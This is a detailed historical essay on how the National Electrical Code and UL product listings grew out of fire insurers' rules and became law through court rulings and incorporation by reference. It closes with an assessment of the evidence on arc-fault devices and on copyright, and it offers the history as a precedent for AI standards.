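# How insurers' electrical rules became law: the National Electrical Code, UL listings and the lesson for AI standards

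## Who wrote the first electrical rules, and why?

The National Electrical Code (the Code) is the rulebook for electrical wiring and equipment in American buildings. Private bodies have written it since 1897, and the non-profit National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) now publishes it as NFPA 70. It is a model code, a set of rules written in the form of law that has no legal force until a government adopts it. Many electrical products carry the mark of a testing laboratory such as Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The mark shows that the product has a listing, the laboratory's published statement that it meets a named safety standard. Roughly, the Code governs installation, while a listing concerns the product itself.

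The National Electrical Code and UL listings both go back to the 1880s and 1890s, when fire insurers had to decide on what terms they would cover buildings with electric light. Insurers did much of the work of creating them, but others helped. Some people who work on rules for artificial intelligence now cite this history as a precedent for voluntary standards, and they usually credit the insurers alone.

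### Fires and the first rules

Early wiring could start fires in several ways. A wire that carries too much current for its thickness heats up, and inside a wall that heat softens the insulation and can char wood. Where insulation fails, current leaks into nearby metal. William Merrill, an insurers' engineer, said in 1896 that leaks into pipes, cornices and structural iron caused more burn-outs than any other single cause, and that in some cases the current had burned through a gas pipe and lit the gas. His remarks are in the minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, the meeting that led to the Code. Fuses, strips of soft metal meant to melt and cut the current before a wire overheats, were unreliable. Another speaker had heard of one marked 50 amperes that carried 140 for over six months.

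A fire insurer took a fixed premium and paid for the damage if the building burned. Insurers based premiums on long experience with candles, stoves and gas, but they had almost no experience with electricity. They could refuse to insure buildings that used it, charge more, or attach conditions.

On 19 October 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters ("underwriter" is the trade's word for an insurer) adopted seven rules for electric lighting, which Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reprints as part of a 1950 history by Jim Lynett, an insurers' official. Wires had to have 50 percent more conductivity than the lamps needed, and two coats of insulation. They had to run at least 2½ inches apart for incandescent lamps and 8 inches apart for arc lamps. Arc lamps, which make light by a continuous discharge between two carbon rods, shed hot particles as they burn, so they had to have glass globes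 closed at the bottom. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply to the Board for permission and send in the number of lamps, an electrician's estimate of the current and at least three feet of the wire. The rules left much to the inspector's judgement. For example, a wire passing through a floor had to be secure against contact with metal "in a manner approved by the Inspector of the Board", with no further detail given.

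The National Board of Fire Underwriters (NBFU), the national association of fire insurance companies, took up the New York rules in 1882, and Boston's board issued a similar set a month later. In a bulletin of 26 January 1882, the Edison Electric Light Co had said it expected the New York rules to become national, and complained that fires from arc lights had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people". The company sold the rival incandescent system, so it had reason to blame arc lamps, but the insurers' own rules also single them out.

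The figure usually cited to show the danger comes from the factory mutuals, insurance companies owned by the New England mills they covered. Mark Earley, who was secretary of the Code's committee for 30 years, writes in *125 and Counting* (2021) that the mutuals reported electrical fires in 23 of the 65 mills they insured, but he gives neither a date nor a source. Other retellings make it 23 fires among 65 mills, which could mean fewer mills were affected, since some may have had more than one fire. The 65 were probably only the mills with electric light, since the number seems too small for companies that covered roughly $700 million of property by 1896. About one fire for every three mills would explain the insurers' alarm, but we can't calculate a fire rate without knowing what period the count covered.

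### Merrill's laboratory

If rules require "approved" materials, someone has to approve them. Merrill, who had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and inspected wiring for the Boston underwriters, urged his employer to start testing electrical equipment before it went on sale. The Boston board refused, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016).

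Merrill's chance came with the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where the builders had run miles of wire through halls faced with plaster and jute. In 1892 the insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. Instead, two underwriters' organisations in Chicago brought Merrill in to inspect the wiring and exhibits, and the insurers wrote the policies, at least partly because of his inspections. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that the fair had no major electrical fire, while Earley writes that the jute front of the electricity building frequently caught fire. Both can be true if those fires were small. A badly designed smokestack caused the fair's deadliest fire, which killed twelve firemen in the cold-storage building.

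In 1894 Merrill opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a Chicago fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional underwriters' bodies. Underwriters Laboratories says some electrical manufacturers also backed it. The bureau's first test, on 24 March 1894, was of an asbestos paper sold as non-combustible insulation. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof but unreliable as an insulator or a barrier to moisture. The NBFU soon began to contribute money, and in 1895 the bureau ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or about $40 a test.

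The bureau became Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. in 1901. Its charter let it contract with manufacturers to test their goods and recommend those goods to insurers, and in 1906 it added a label for individual products. After it separated financially from the NBFU in 1917, its income came from fees that manufacturers owed whether their products passed or failed.

### The industry had been writing rules too

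The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules give good reason to doubt that the insurers wrote the rules alone, because the first business of the March 1896 meeting was a grievance.

William Brophy presented it for the National Electric Light Association, the power companies' trade body. In February 1890 the association had begun seeking a single set of wiring rules that every insurance board would accept. That August its committee met delegates from 14 insurance organisations and men from the big electrical manufacturers at Cape May. They founded a joint bureau, and a subcommittee merged the existing rules into one code, which insurers' associations around the country generally accepted. But the bureau's president, an insurance man, never called another meeting. As a result, Brophy complained, the electrical interests had been "excluded from any participation" in making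 new rules or amending old ones.

This is a lobby's account, but an insurers' man who had been at Cape May, William McDevitt of the Philadelphia underwriters, confirmed it. He added that he had later proposed inviting the lighting companies into an association of electrical inspectors, and that some members had opposed the idea.

The insurers' inspectors had meanwhile organised on their own. According to Lynett's account, reproduced by Mike Holt Enterprises, C. M. Goddard of the New England Insurance Exchange called a meeting of inspectors in 1893 that formed the Underwriters' National Electric Association, which published a national code on 28 March that year. The 1896 meeting founded the Conference. Earley says it created the Underwriters' association, but that cannot be right, since the association's delegate, E. A. Fitzgerald, is on the attendance list.

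The delegates had five sets of rules in front of them, printed in parallel columns. Three were American (those of the light association, the NBFU and the factory mutuals) and two were English. The usual account, found in Earley, that five incompatible codes had emerged across the United States by 1896 therefore also needs correcting. American rules were still a muddle, since cities such as Boston and Pittsburgh enforced their own requirements and the chairman counted five separate bureaus passing on electrical work in New York City alone.

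The three American codes differed on how much current a wire could carry. For No. 0000, the thickest wire in the ordinary gauge, the light association and the factory mutuals allowed 175 amperes. The NBFU, the national insurers' body, allowed 218, a quarter more, so on this point it was more lenient than the industry. Merrill wanted fewer fuses, and he explained that higher limits on the small wires let installers do without a separate fuse at each lamp cord. The Edison company in Boston wanted thick wires because its customers kept adding lamps and it got the blame when the service was poor.

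### Who should have a seat?

The light association's committee, under William Hammer, had called the 1896 meeting. Of the 22 men on the attendance list, four came from insurance bodies. General Electric sent two and Westinghouse one. The telegraph and telephone companies, the street railways, the electrical engineers and the American Institute of Architects were represented too, and Brophy also served as the delegate of the fire engineers.

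They had different reasons for wanting one code. The light association's president complained that power companies were constantly told to throw out stock that no longer met the rules. Charles Scott of Westinghouse thought a high specification would protect makers of good equipment from cheap competitors, as long as it did not raise the price of materials enough to hold back electrical work.

Alfred Stone, the architects' delegate, asked whether manufacturers belonged at the meeting. Some were present, but others, such as Western Electric, were not. "I think the moral force of what we do depends on whom we represent," he said. A committee of five proposed a compromise under which manufacturers' representatives would be associate delegates, who could do everything except vote on the rules. Stone reported that the committee's strongest advocate of this came from a company that dealt in electrical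 appliances. This must have been S. Dana Greene of General Electric. Postal Telegraph's representative protested that his company manufactured nothing, but was told that it was still a commercial enterprise. The delegates later reopened the plan on other grounds, but the final version kept the clause on associate delegates.

Greene described the voting bodies as unconnected with the commercial production of apparatus or electricity, but one of them was the association of companies that sold electricity. The insurers had money at stake too. In practice, the voting rule kept single firms from voting but let whole trades vote through their associations. This still helped, because a trade association has less reason than one manufacturer to write a rule that favors a particular product.

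A committee of seven did the drafting, and insurers made up a larger share of it than of the full meeting. Merrill successfully pressed for the inspectors' association to have a seat separate from the NBFU's. With the factory mutuals' seat, that gave insurers three of the seven, while the engineers, the street railways, the light association and the architects had one each. Hammer then joined as an eighth member. The committee also worked mainly from the NBFU's text, although that text descended from the joint code of 1890–91.

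Cost came up repeatedly. Francis Jones of Postal Telegraph warned that very high standards would "stagnate the whole business", as he said the Board of Trade's had done in London. He gave no figures, and his example was weak because the Board of Trade's latest rules were looser than all three American codes, at least on the heating of wires. They let a fully loaded wire warm by 30°F, while the NBFU allowed 25°F and the other two codes allowed 18°F.

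Stone had a better case from his own practice. The existing rules required concealed wires to run in insulated tubing. Only two or three patented products met that requirement, and their price was keeping people from wiring their houses. Most speakers thought well-insulated wire in plain iron pipe would do. Merrill was unsure, because a rough edge inside the pipe could cut the insulation. The meeting left the question to the committee.

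Stone also moved to delete the list of wires approved by maker's name, because a maker might win approval and then let the quality slip. Merrill answered that a man in Racine, Wisconsin, with a coil of wire in his shop had no means of testing it against a specification. He said inspectors in the field needed names, but conceded that a rule-writing conference could leave them out, and the motion carried. The basic arrangement is still to put the rules in one document and the approved products in another. By 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies were advising mills to name the Code in their electrical contracts for the work and a list of approved fittings, revised quarterly, for the parts.

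### The Code of 1897

According to Earley, the committee sent its draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. The final text became the 1897 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*. Its opening pages list nine associations whose delegates had voted unanimously to recommend it, though the associations themselves had not yet ratified it when it went to press. Three of the nine were insurers' bodies, and none was a manufacturer.

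It has 72 rules, sorted by the wiring's location and voltage. Before listing them, it states the general principle that conductors, "however well insulated, should always be treated as bare". Installers should assume that the insulation will eventually fail and arrange the wires so that no harm results. Rule 14 applies this principle to wires that go through walls or floors. Each wire must run through a one-piece tube that lines the whole hole and is made of glass, porcelain or a similar material that neither burns nor absorbs water. If the wire's covering wears through, the bare copper touches the tube instead of a wooden joist. The 1881 rule on the same point had left the method to the inspector.

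Rule 16 settled the argument about current. No. 0000 wire could now carry 210 amperes with a rubber covering, slightly under the NBFU's old figure and well above the light association's, and 312 with a weatherproof covering. A note explains that the lower limit was meant to keep heat from slowly spoiling the rubber, not set out of fear that the insulation would catch fire. Other rules left inspectors plenty of discretion. For example, a transformer could go inside an ordinary building only with special permission from the local inspection department.

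Lynett, who worked for the National Board of Fire Underwriters (NBFU), wrote in 1950 that no one group or faction had dominated the Code from 1897 onwards. The Code's title page is a little at odds with this, since it presents the text as the "Rules and Requirements" of the NBFU, as recommended by the insurers' inspectors. The evidence from 1896 suggests he was about half right. The insurers supplied the working text, the publisher and the largest bloc on the drafting committee, but they did not have a majority on it, and the power companies had brought the groups together.

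The inspectors' association sponsored the Code until 1911, when the association dissolved and the NFPA took over. Merrill, who had helped draft the first edition and still ran the laboratory, was the NFPA's president from 1910 to 1911.

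## How did the Code and UL listings become legally binding?

In 1896, an insurer could refuse to cover a badly wired building but could not make anyone rewire it. Delegates to the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules discussed this on their first morning, before they had a national code. Morris Mead of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity did not want the rules to rest on "Please, will you." He said that underwriters had strong power in some places, but that other places needed ordinances and state law.

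Pittsburgh already had ordinances, and its council had set up an inspection bureau under powers from the state legislature. The bureau's manual contained both those laws and wiring rules from an underwriters' association. Mead expected to add whatever the Conference agreed on.

William Brophy said that Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of electric wires. In his experience, legitimate contractors gave no trouble, but men who did not know the trade did. They charged less than proper work cost, told neither the insurance board nor the city inspector about the job, and tried to conceal it afterwards. Brophy wanted the state to amend its law to reach these men, and he looked forward to having some of them "behind the bars". An insurer that found out about such work could do little except refuse to insure the customer.

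The 1897 Code left discretionary decisions to "the Inspection Department having jurisdiction", which could be an insurers' office or a city bureau. A city could therefore adopt the text without changing it.

### One city's ordinance

In May 1923 the trustees of Torrance, California, voted four to none to make the National Board of Fire Underwriters' Code binding on new electrical work in the city's buildings. *Ordinance No. 53* (1923), printed in full in the Torrance Herald, required the work to conform to the Code "then in force at the time the work is done". A City Electrician appointed by the council supervised the work and could add rules if the council approved them and they did not conflict with the Code. The inspection department of the Board of Fire Underwriters of the Pacific, an insurers' body, made the final decision in disputes over the Code's meaning. Private bodies therefore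 wrote, revised and interpreted most of Torrance's electrical law, while the city supplied an inspector and penalties.

An electrical contractor paid three dollars a quarter for a licence and took out a permit before each job. When the work was ready, he asked for an inspection. The City Electrician then left a notice at the meter marked "inspected and accepted" or "inspected and condemned". If the work passed and the contractor had paid the fees, the City Electrician issued a certificate. Until then, nobody could use current in the building except under a temporary permission of up to 30 days, and the power company could not connect the building without the City Electrician's written consent.

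If he later found dangerous or faulty equipment, he wrote to the owner, who had five days to fix it. After that he could disconnect it, and anyone who supplied it with electricity before he gave permission broke the law. A violation was a misdemeanour with a fine of $10 to $100, and an offender who did not pay could go to the county jail. His authority to keep the electricity off was probably more effective than these modest fines, since it needed no trial and worked on owners who had no insurance. Power, telephone and railway companies were exempt from most of the ordinance.

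The California Supreme Court's decision in *Gaylord v. City of Pasadena* (1917) suggests that an inspector did not need a written code to have this kind of power, even though courts dislike officials who condemn property on their own opinion. Pasadena let its city electrician condemn any existing wiring that he found dangerous to life or property, and the ordinance did not list what counted as dangerous. He had to describe the defects and the remedy in writing and allow up to ten days for repairs. The owner could appeal to the city council, and if that failed, the electrician could have the power company cut off the supply.

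Robert Gaylord, a homeowner, sued, and the trial court held that this power was arbitrary. The California Supreme Court disagreed. It thought no ordinance could define every dangerous condition in advance without becoming oppressive itself, and it presumed the electrician was competent and would act fairly. Gaylord still won, because the trial court had also found his wiring safe and the Supreme Court accepted that finding over the electrician's.

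So in California, at least, a city did not need the Code to condemn bad wiring. The Code was more useful for new work, where a contractor has to know what will pass inspection before closing up the wall.

### Kansas rejects the Code

Kansas put the Code into state law with one sentence in its fire-prevention act: "All electric wiring shall be in accordance with the national electrical code." The state then charged some theatre operators with misdemeanours because their wiring did not run in conduit (protective pipe) or armoured cable. The trial court threw out the charges. The state appealed, and its lawyers admitted that they mainly wanted an authoritative ruling. In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Supreme Court of Kansas held the provision void.

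The judges objected mainly to delegation, because under the state constitution only the legislature could make law. Courts had sometimes let a legislature punish people for breaking the rules of an official body it had created, such as a railroad commission. According to the Supreme Court of Kansas, no court had allowed this for a private organisation's rules. The Code's sponsors revised it every two years, so an owner might pay to comply and then find that the sponsors had met in Chicago or New Orleans and changed the rules.

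The judges also objected that people could not find out what the law was. Kansas had to publish its laws officially, and the judges saw "no practical way" for an average property owner to learn what the Code required. This seems overstated, since the same opinion describes the 1915 edition as a pocket manual. Their stronger objection was that a Kansan could ask a legislative committee to change a bill, but had no right to ask the same of a conference of underwriters and electricians that met "here, there or anywhere in North America".

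The judges said that if the legislature wanted a rule from the Code, it should copy out the rule, pass it through both houses, send it to the governor and publish it. That might work for a rule about theatre wiring, but adopting the whole Code, which covered subjects from switchboards to ships, would have meant passing a technical manual as a statute every two years.

### Dated editions

Governments found they could meet most of the objection more easily by naming one dated edition. With fixed-edition adoption, lawmakers can read the text before they vote, and the private authors can't change the law later. Torrance had chosen latest-edition adoption, which changes the law whenever the authors publish a new edition. The Kansas statute named no edition, and the judges took it to follow every revision.

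Seventy years later, the state's attorney general considered a statute that based electricians' examinations on a private firm's standards as they stood on 1 July 1986. Stephan (1989), in *Attorney General Opinion No. 89-41*, concluded that the legislature could adopt a private text as long as it kept the final say, but that deleting the date would make the statute unconstitutional. The City of Lawrence, Kansas (2017), accordingly adopted the "2014 Edition" of the Code, with exceptions, through incorporation by reference, which makes an outside text binding by naming it instead of reprinting it. Specifying the edition addresses the delegation problem but does little for access to the text, which later became the subject of a copyright dispute.

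Oregon's judges made the same distinction in an accident case. Les Hillman, a painter, was clearing beams from a burned-out building when his heel apparently touched part of a power district's equipment that carried about 12,470 volts. A jury awarded him $82,500 after the trial judge told jurors that violating the electrical codes in the ways Hillman alleged was negligence in itself. The Code's legal status therefore affected damages as well as fines.

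An Oregon statute made the latest edition of the Code on file each 1 July the state's electrical code for the following fiscal year. The Supreme Court of Oregon struck this down in *Hillman v. Northern Wasco County PUD* (1958) and upheld an order for a new trial. The court found it "difficult to conceive of a delegation of legislative power more certain or complete".

The Supreme Court of Oregon also ruled on the National Electrical Safety Code, a separate rulebook that covers power lines. It held that the state's utility commission could adopt a particular edition after a hearing but could not accept future changes in advance. The court had good evidence for this in the preface to the 1948 edition. There, the National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency that sponsored the rulebook, wrote that it had left final decisions to committees and accepted some details it might not itself approve.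 If the sponsor would not vouch for every rule, the commission could hardly assume that the next edition would suit Oregon. The statutes of Oregon (2011) follow the ruling closely. They name the 1973 edition and let the commission adopt a later one by rule, provided it is already in effect.

Culver City, California, gave the Code less force. Where neither the city nor the state had a specific rule, its ordinance made following the Code prima facie evidence of safe work, meaning that it was enough to show the work was safe unless someone proved otherwise. A contractor named R. W. Agnew challenged the ordinance, and the California Court of Appeal struck down this clause too in *Agnew v. City of Culver City* (1956). The judges said the clause let the Code's writers decide what was a crime and change that decision at any time.

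The decision seems harsh, because the clause gave contractors one way to show that their work was safe and did not rule out others. But the California Courts of Appeal cited an Arizona ruling against a similar clause in Tucson, and another from Massachusetts, where a city had made its wiring permits depend on the National Board of Fire Underwriters' rules.

The same judges relied on the Pasadena case to uphold several clauses that let Culver City's inspector approve particular things, such as the reuse of old materials. So a California city could let its inspector decide about individual buildings, but it could not leave its general rules to a private committee. Torrance's ordinance would probably have failed this test if anyone had challenged it in court.

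States now usually adopt dated editions, and since each chooses when to move, several editions are in force at once. Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC Adoption List* gave this picture in early December 2026:

| Edition of the Code | States |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10, including Washington from 31 December |
| 2023 | 18 |
| 2020 | 14 |
| 2017 | 1 (Tennessee) |
| 2008 | 1 (Indiana, which uses the 2017 edition for one- and two-family houses) |
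| No statewide adoption | 6 (Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Mississippi, Missouri, Nevada) |

Counts of the states using each edition differ. Morris (2026), in *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code*, counted 19 states using the 2023 edition and six using the 2026 edition in September 2026. Later adoptions explain only some of the difference. For example, Morris lists Vermont as still working towards the 2023 edition, while Mike Holt Enterprises lists that edition as in force there since November 2025. The NFPA advertises the Code as "enforced in all 50 states", which is true only if local adoption is included.

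Adopting fixed editions delays updates. Wisconsin moved from the 2017 edition to the 2023 one in September 2026, when other states were already using the 2026 edition. The delay also gives a state time to review what it is adopting. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *NEC 2026 adoption review 092525 minutes* (2025) show officials going through the new edition's changes almost a year before it took effect in the state.

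### From "approved" to listed

The Code also brought UL's product decisions into the law, mostly through the word "approved". The 1897 edition calls for fuses of approved design, approved insulating coverings and, for some motors, an approved case. The word seems to have come from the insurers. In 1896 William Merrill noticed that the printed comparison of the rival codes italicized "approved" throughout the National Board of Fire Underwriters' rules. He took the italics to mark what the insurers had added to the power companies' text.

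For motor cases, the 1897 edition expressly left approval to the local inspection department. Two years later, the National Board of Fire Underwriters issued a supplement listing approved fittings, so wiremen could know in advance what would pass. By 1915, as the Kansas judges noted with some suspicion, the Code directed inventors who wanted recognition for a new device to Underwriters' Laboratories in Chicago or New York. A local inspector might be free to disagree with UL, but he had no laboratory to test devices himself. A city that adopted the Code therefore tended to get UL's judgement along with it, even if its ordinance never mentioned UL.

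Other ordinances named UL directly. In Culver City, a UL listing was prima facie evidence that electrical materials were safe. For fluorescent fixtures and some other lights, the city required a label from UL or another "recognized testing laboratory" before they could be installed. In Agnew's lawsuit, the court struck down both clauses, as it did the clause on the Code, because they left private bodies to decide what was lawful.

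A government can reduce this problem by setting its own conditions for who may test. The federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, does this by recognising laboratories, which still test the products. In a notice from OSHA (1995), UL, by then a century old, had to apply like any other laboratory. It had to show that it had proper equipment, trained staff, written test procedures and a calibration programme, and it stated that it also inspected production runs at factories. According to a later OSHA notice, recognition means that an organisation has met the legal requirements and can carry out independent safety testing and certification. Recognition covers only particular sites and test standards, and UL had to apply again to add more. Other laboratories can qualify on the same terms, so federal law treats UL's mark as one of several.

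### Why did governments adopt the Code?

The simplest explanation is that cities needed rules and could not easily write them. Torrance's five trustees left even the interpretation of the Code to the insurers. Pittsburgh had its own electrical bureau and still borrowed an underwriters' text. Similarly, according to a 1950 article in Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*, nobody needed to develop another code because this one was sufficient, as proved by its adoption in cities all over the country. That proof is circular, since cities might also have adopted a mediocre code if it was free, ready to use and less work than writing their own.

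The power companies' complaints about wasted stock showed that industry had its own reasons to want uniform rules. Those reasons help explain why large firms supported the Code, but they don't explain as well why a town council would vote for it. Brophy's complaint about cut-price wiremen suggests a more local motive. A contractor who did the work properly lost jobs to people who didn't, and a licence and an inspection would protect his trade as well as the public.

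It also helped that insurers' inspectors had applied rules like these for years before the Code. The plan for the 1896 Conference made room for municipal authorities, and by 1915 a national association of electrical inspectors was among the Code's sponsors. But an early article in IAEI Magazine, the inspectors' own journal, reports that the industry saw inspectors as an "unorganized police force" that promoted disorder. A shared rulebook would have been attractive partly because inspectors disagreed with one another.

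The hardest explanation to judge is that insurers pushed cities into adopting the Code by threatening higher premiums. They had a means of doing so. *Origins of Public Protection Grading*, by the insurance-data company ISO, says that the National Board of Fire Underwriters began grading cities' fire risk after a run of disasters that included the Baltimore fire of 1904. Insurers have used the grades in setting premiums since 1909, and ISO says that cities improved their fire protection in response. The insurers had already written to the NFPA about grading towns in 1902, in a letter that Schulte (2013) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 199*.

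The insurers also published model building codes for local governments to copy into law, one for large cities in 1905 and another for small towns in 1914 (Schulte, 2011, *Fire Protection History-Part 44*).

This evidence doesn't show that cities got better grades for adopting the electrical Code. According to an appeal for fire prevention in the Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 173* (2013), the insurers' city surveys covered water supplies, fire departments, alarms and the danger of large fires spreading. That list doesn't include electrical rules, though faulty wiring could have come under the last item. The title of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *Standard schedule for grading cities and towns of the United States* (1916) mentions "physical conditions" as well as fire defences, so wiring may have affected grades by then.

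A bigger problem for this theory is that Pittsburgh's ordinances and the Massachusetts law on wire inspectors were in force by March 1896, thirteen years before insurers began using the grades to set premiums. Grading may have helped the Code spread to more cities after 1909, but it cannot explain why the first cities began enforcing electrical rules.

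## What did the public gain and lose when private rules became law?

### Fewer fires?

The main public benefit claimed for the Code is fewer fires. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, says that electrical standards "save lives" and gives the example of the arc-fault circuit interrupter, a circuit breaker that also responds to dangerous sparking. This is a good test case because national fire statistics cover the years before and after UL published its standard and the Code began requiring the device.

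An ordinary breaker cuts the power when a wire carries too much current, but some faults can start a fire without tripping it. An arc, which is a discharge of electricity across a gap or through damaged insulation, can reach several thousand degrees Celsius. Lee, Trotta and King describe two kinds in *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires*. If a wire breaks or works loose, current can arc across the gap, but the lamp or appliance on the circuit still limits it to a normal level, so the breaker never trips. If the insulation between two wires fails, the current is larger, but it often comes in bursts too brief to trip the breaker's thermal switch and too weak to trip its magnetic one. They cite a UL study of 80 homes, in which a short circuit would have tripped a fairly sensitive 15-ampere breaker at 84 percent of the outlets, compared with below 69 percent for an arc,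 which restricts the current.

The newer device monitors the pattern of the current. Motors and light switches arc in normal use, usually in a way that repeats with each cycle of the supply, while dangerous arcs are irregular. UL's standard requires the device to trip if arcing occurs in eight of the 60 half cycles that pass in half a second. A listing requires more than 75 tests. In some, a blade cuts through a live cable, and in others, testers run dimmers, power tools and fluorescent lamps to check that the power stays on.

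Lee and his co-authors worked for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency. Its staff ran similar tests on early models from several makers, and all the models passed. But the device can't detect a glowing connection, which is a bad joint that gets red-hot without arcing, and an arc sometimes starts a fire before the device cuts the power.

UL published its standard for the devices in February 1999. Trout and colleagues date it to late 1996, but that version was a draft, which a manufacturers' task force wrote with UL's participation. The 1999 edition of the Code required the devices on bedroom circuits in new homes from 2002. According to Electrical Contractor's *Protecting Like It's 1999*, the technology had no real field history at that point, and starting with bedrooms was a way to get some. So the Code's writers made the devices compulsory before they knew how well the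 technology worked in people's houses.

Trout and colleagues give two figures for the benefit. The first is the Commission engineers' estimate that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. *Electrical Fires and Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupter Protection* (2017), by the insurance-industry research institute IBHS, traces this estimate to a 2003 Commission paper. The requirement was then only a year old, so the estimate must be a forecast. The second figure is the fall in home fires involving electrical failure, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

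The year-by-year estimates behind the second figure come from the NFPA. ASHI (2024), the home inspectors' association, attached them to a statement for Rhode Island's legislature:

| Year | Home fires involving electrical failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 75,000 | |
| 1996 | 63,400 | Draft standard |
| 1998 | 57,900 | |
| 1999 | 46,000 | UL standard; fire reporting system changes |
| 2002 | 54,300 | Bedroom requirement takes effect |
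| 2012 | 40,900 | |
| 2016 | 45,300 | |

The count was already down to 46,000 in 1999, three years before any builder had to install the device. Much of that drop probably came from the change in reporting, and the NFPA warns that its estimates for 1999 to 2001 are highly uncertain. From 2002 to 2019, the count fell about 15 percent. Electrical News credits the devices with part of the decline since the 1980 peak, but by 1998 the count had already dropped by 17,100.

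Even the 15 percent is too much to credit to the requirement. *Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters* (2017), in which the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) argues against the mandate, cites a Commission study from the 1980s that found that 85 percent of electrical fires occurred in homes more than 20 years old. In 2019 no home built under the requirement was more than 17 years old. If the pattern from the 1980s still held, preventing half of the electrical fires in all homes up to 20 years old would have cut the national total by only 7 or 8 percent.

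The true effect was probably smaller, because the rule at first covered only bedrooms, where 12 percent of these fires started in 2012–2016. Bedrooms accounted for a quarter of the injuries, though, so they were a sensible place to begin. Later editions extended the requirement to most living areas and to altered circuits in existing homes, which would increase the effect a little. An effect of a few percent would be very hard to find in these statistics, because the NFPA's estimate rose by 12 percent between 2012 and 2013 alone.

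Other national figures provide little support for the case. The U.S. Fire Administration, which counts these fires more narrowly, reports an 11 percent increase in residential electrical malfunction fires from 2012 to 2021, while the requirement was spreading to more rooms. The country also had more homes and older wiring by the end of the decade, so the increase doesn't show that the devices failed. In NFPA's *Fire Safety in the US since 1980*, electrical distribution and lighting equipment accounts for 9 percent of home fires in both 1980 and 2018. Fires from wiring and lighting therefore seem to have fallen about as fast as home fires in general, which suggests that much of the decline had causes that were not specifically electrical.

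Builders have an obvious interest, since they have to install the devices. IBHS put the extra cost at $400 to $470 for a typical new house, or about 0.15 percent of its price. Manufacturers' representatives also opposed the mandate in 1998, even though breaker makers stood to gain from it. One representative called the benefit in new homes "speculative at best".

The builders' main argument is that new homes were already much safer because earlier editions of the Code had required grounded cable, more outlets (and so fewer extension cords) and wires set back from the face of the wall, where nails could not reach them. The best support comes from Smith and McCoskrie's *What Causes Wiring Fires in Residences?*, which analysed 149 fires that 16 fire departments investigated in detail in the early 1980s. Homes over 40 years old had fires at about three times the rate of homes aged 11 to 20. This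 could be because each generation of rules made houses safer, but it fits equally well with wiring wearing out, and comparing old and new houses at a single point in time can't separate the two explanations.

The same investigations give more direct evidence on whether following the Code matters. Improper alterations contributed to 37 percent of the fires, and most of that work seems to have ignored the Code. In one house, someone had wrapped new cable around the original wires without soldering the joints, then buried them in insulation. Faulty products contributed to only 11 percent of the fires, which might be a sign that listing works. To estimate from these shares how many fires the Code and listing prevented, we would need to know how many houses with equally bad wiring, or with unlisted products, did not burn. The departments also chose which fires to investigate and left out many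 of the worst because too little evidence survived.

I would still be surprised if the Code as a whole had prevented only a few fires, because investigators keep tracing fires to things it bans.

 

### Finding out what the law is

In 1972 OSHA made the 1971 edition of the Code binding on employers through incorporation by reference. It did not have to consult employers first, because Congress had given it two years to adopt existing consensus standards without the usual notice and hearings.

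The following year an inspector visited Leader Evaporator, a firm of about 20 people that made maple-sugar evaporators in St. Albans, Vermont. OSHA cited it for 16 minor violations, with proposed penalties totalling $220. Two of these came from the Code. The building's wiring had no proper ground connection, and neither did portable tools such as drills and grinders, so a fault could have given a worker a shock. The firm admitted this but argued that it had not been given fair notice, because OSHA's regulations referred to the Code without setting out what it required.

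The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' appeals, rejected the defence by two votes to one. In *Leader Evaporator, Inc* (1976), the majority relied on a federal statute that treats an outside text as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, approves its incorporation. Because OSHA had published its regulations in the Federal Register, the majority presumed that both conditions were met. Leader could have offered evidence to the contrary but did not.

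Commissioner Moran wrote in dissent that, to read the Code, the firm would have had to buy a 500-page book from the NFPA or travel from St. Albans to OSHA's regional office in Boston. It would then have read in the book's introduction that the Code was purely advisory. OSHA had adopted other texts the same way. Moran put the total at more than 20,000 standards, which would fill a five-foot shelf and cost hundreds of dollars. A House subcommittee had already urged OSHA to stop the practice and print the rules in full.

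Moran had the stronger practical argument, which the Kansas judges had also made in 1919. But Leader was a weak case for it. The firm never showed that it had looked for the Code and failed to get it, and a manufacturer could probably afford one book. The burden would be heavier for a small employer trying to work out which of the 20,000 standards applied.

### Who may publish it?

The internet could have solved most of Moran's problem, but the standards bodies own the copyright in their texts and sell copies. When the non-profit Public.Resource.Org posted legally binding standards online for free, the NFPA joined a lawsuit against it led by ASTM, a large publisher of technical standards. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2023 that non-commercial publication of standards incorporated into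 law was fair use, which is copying allowed without the copyright owner's consent.

ASTM then sued UpCodes, a for-profit company that runs a searchable database of building codes. Anyone with a free account can read the codes, and subscribers pay for extra tools. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises the dispute over ten ASTM standards that a model building code had incorporated and that Philadelphia and other places had made law. In April 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Philadelphia, refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down while the case continued. The court thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use.

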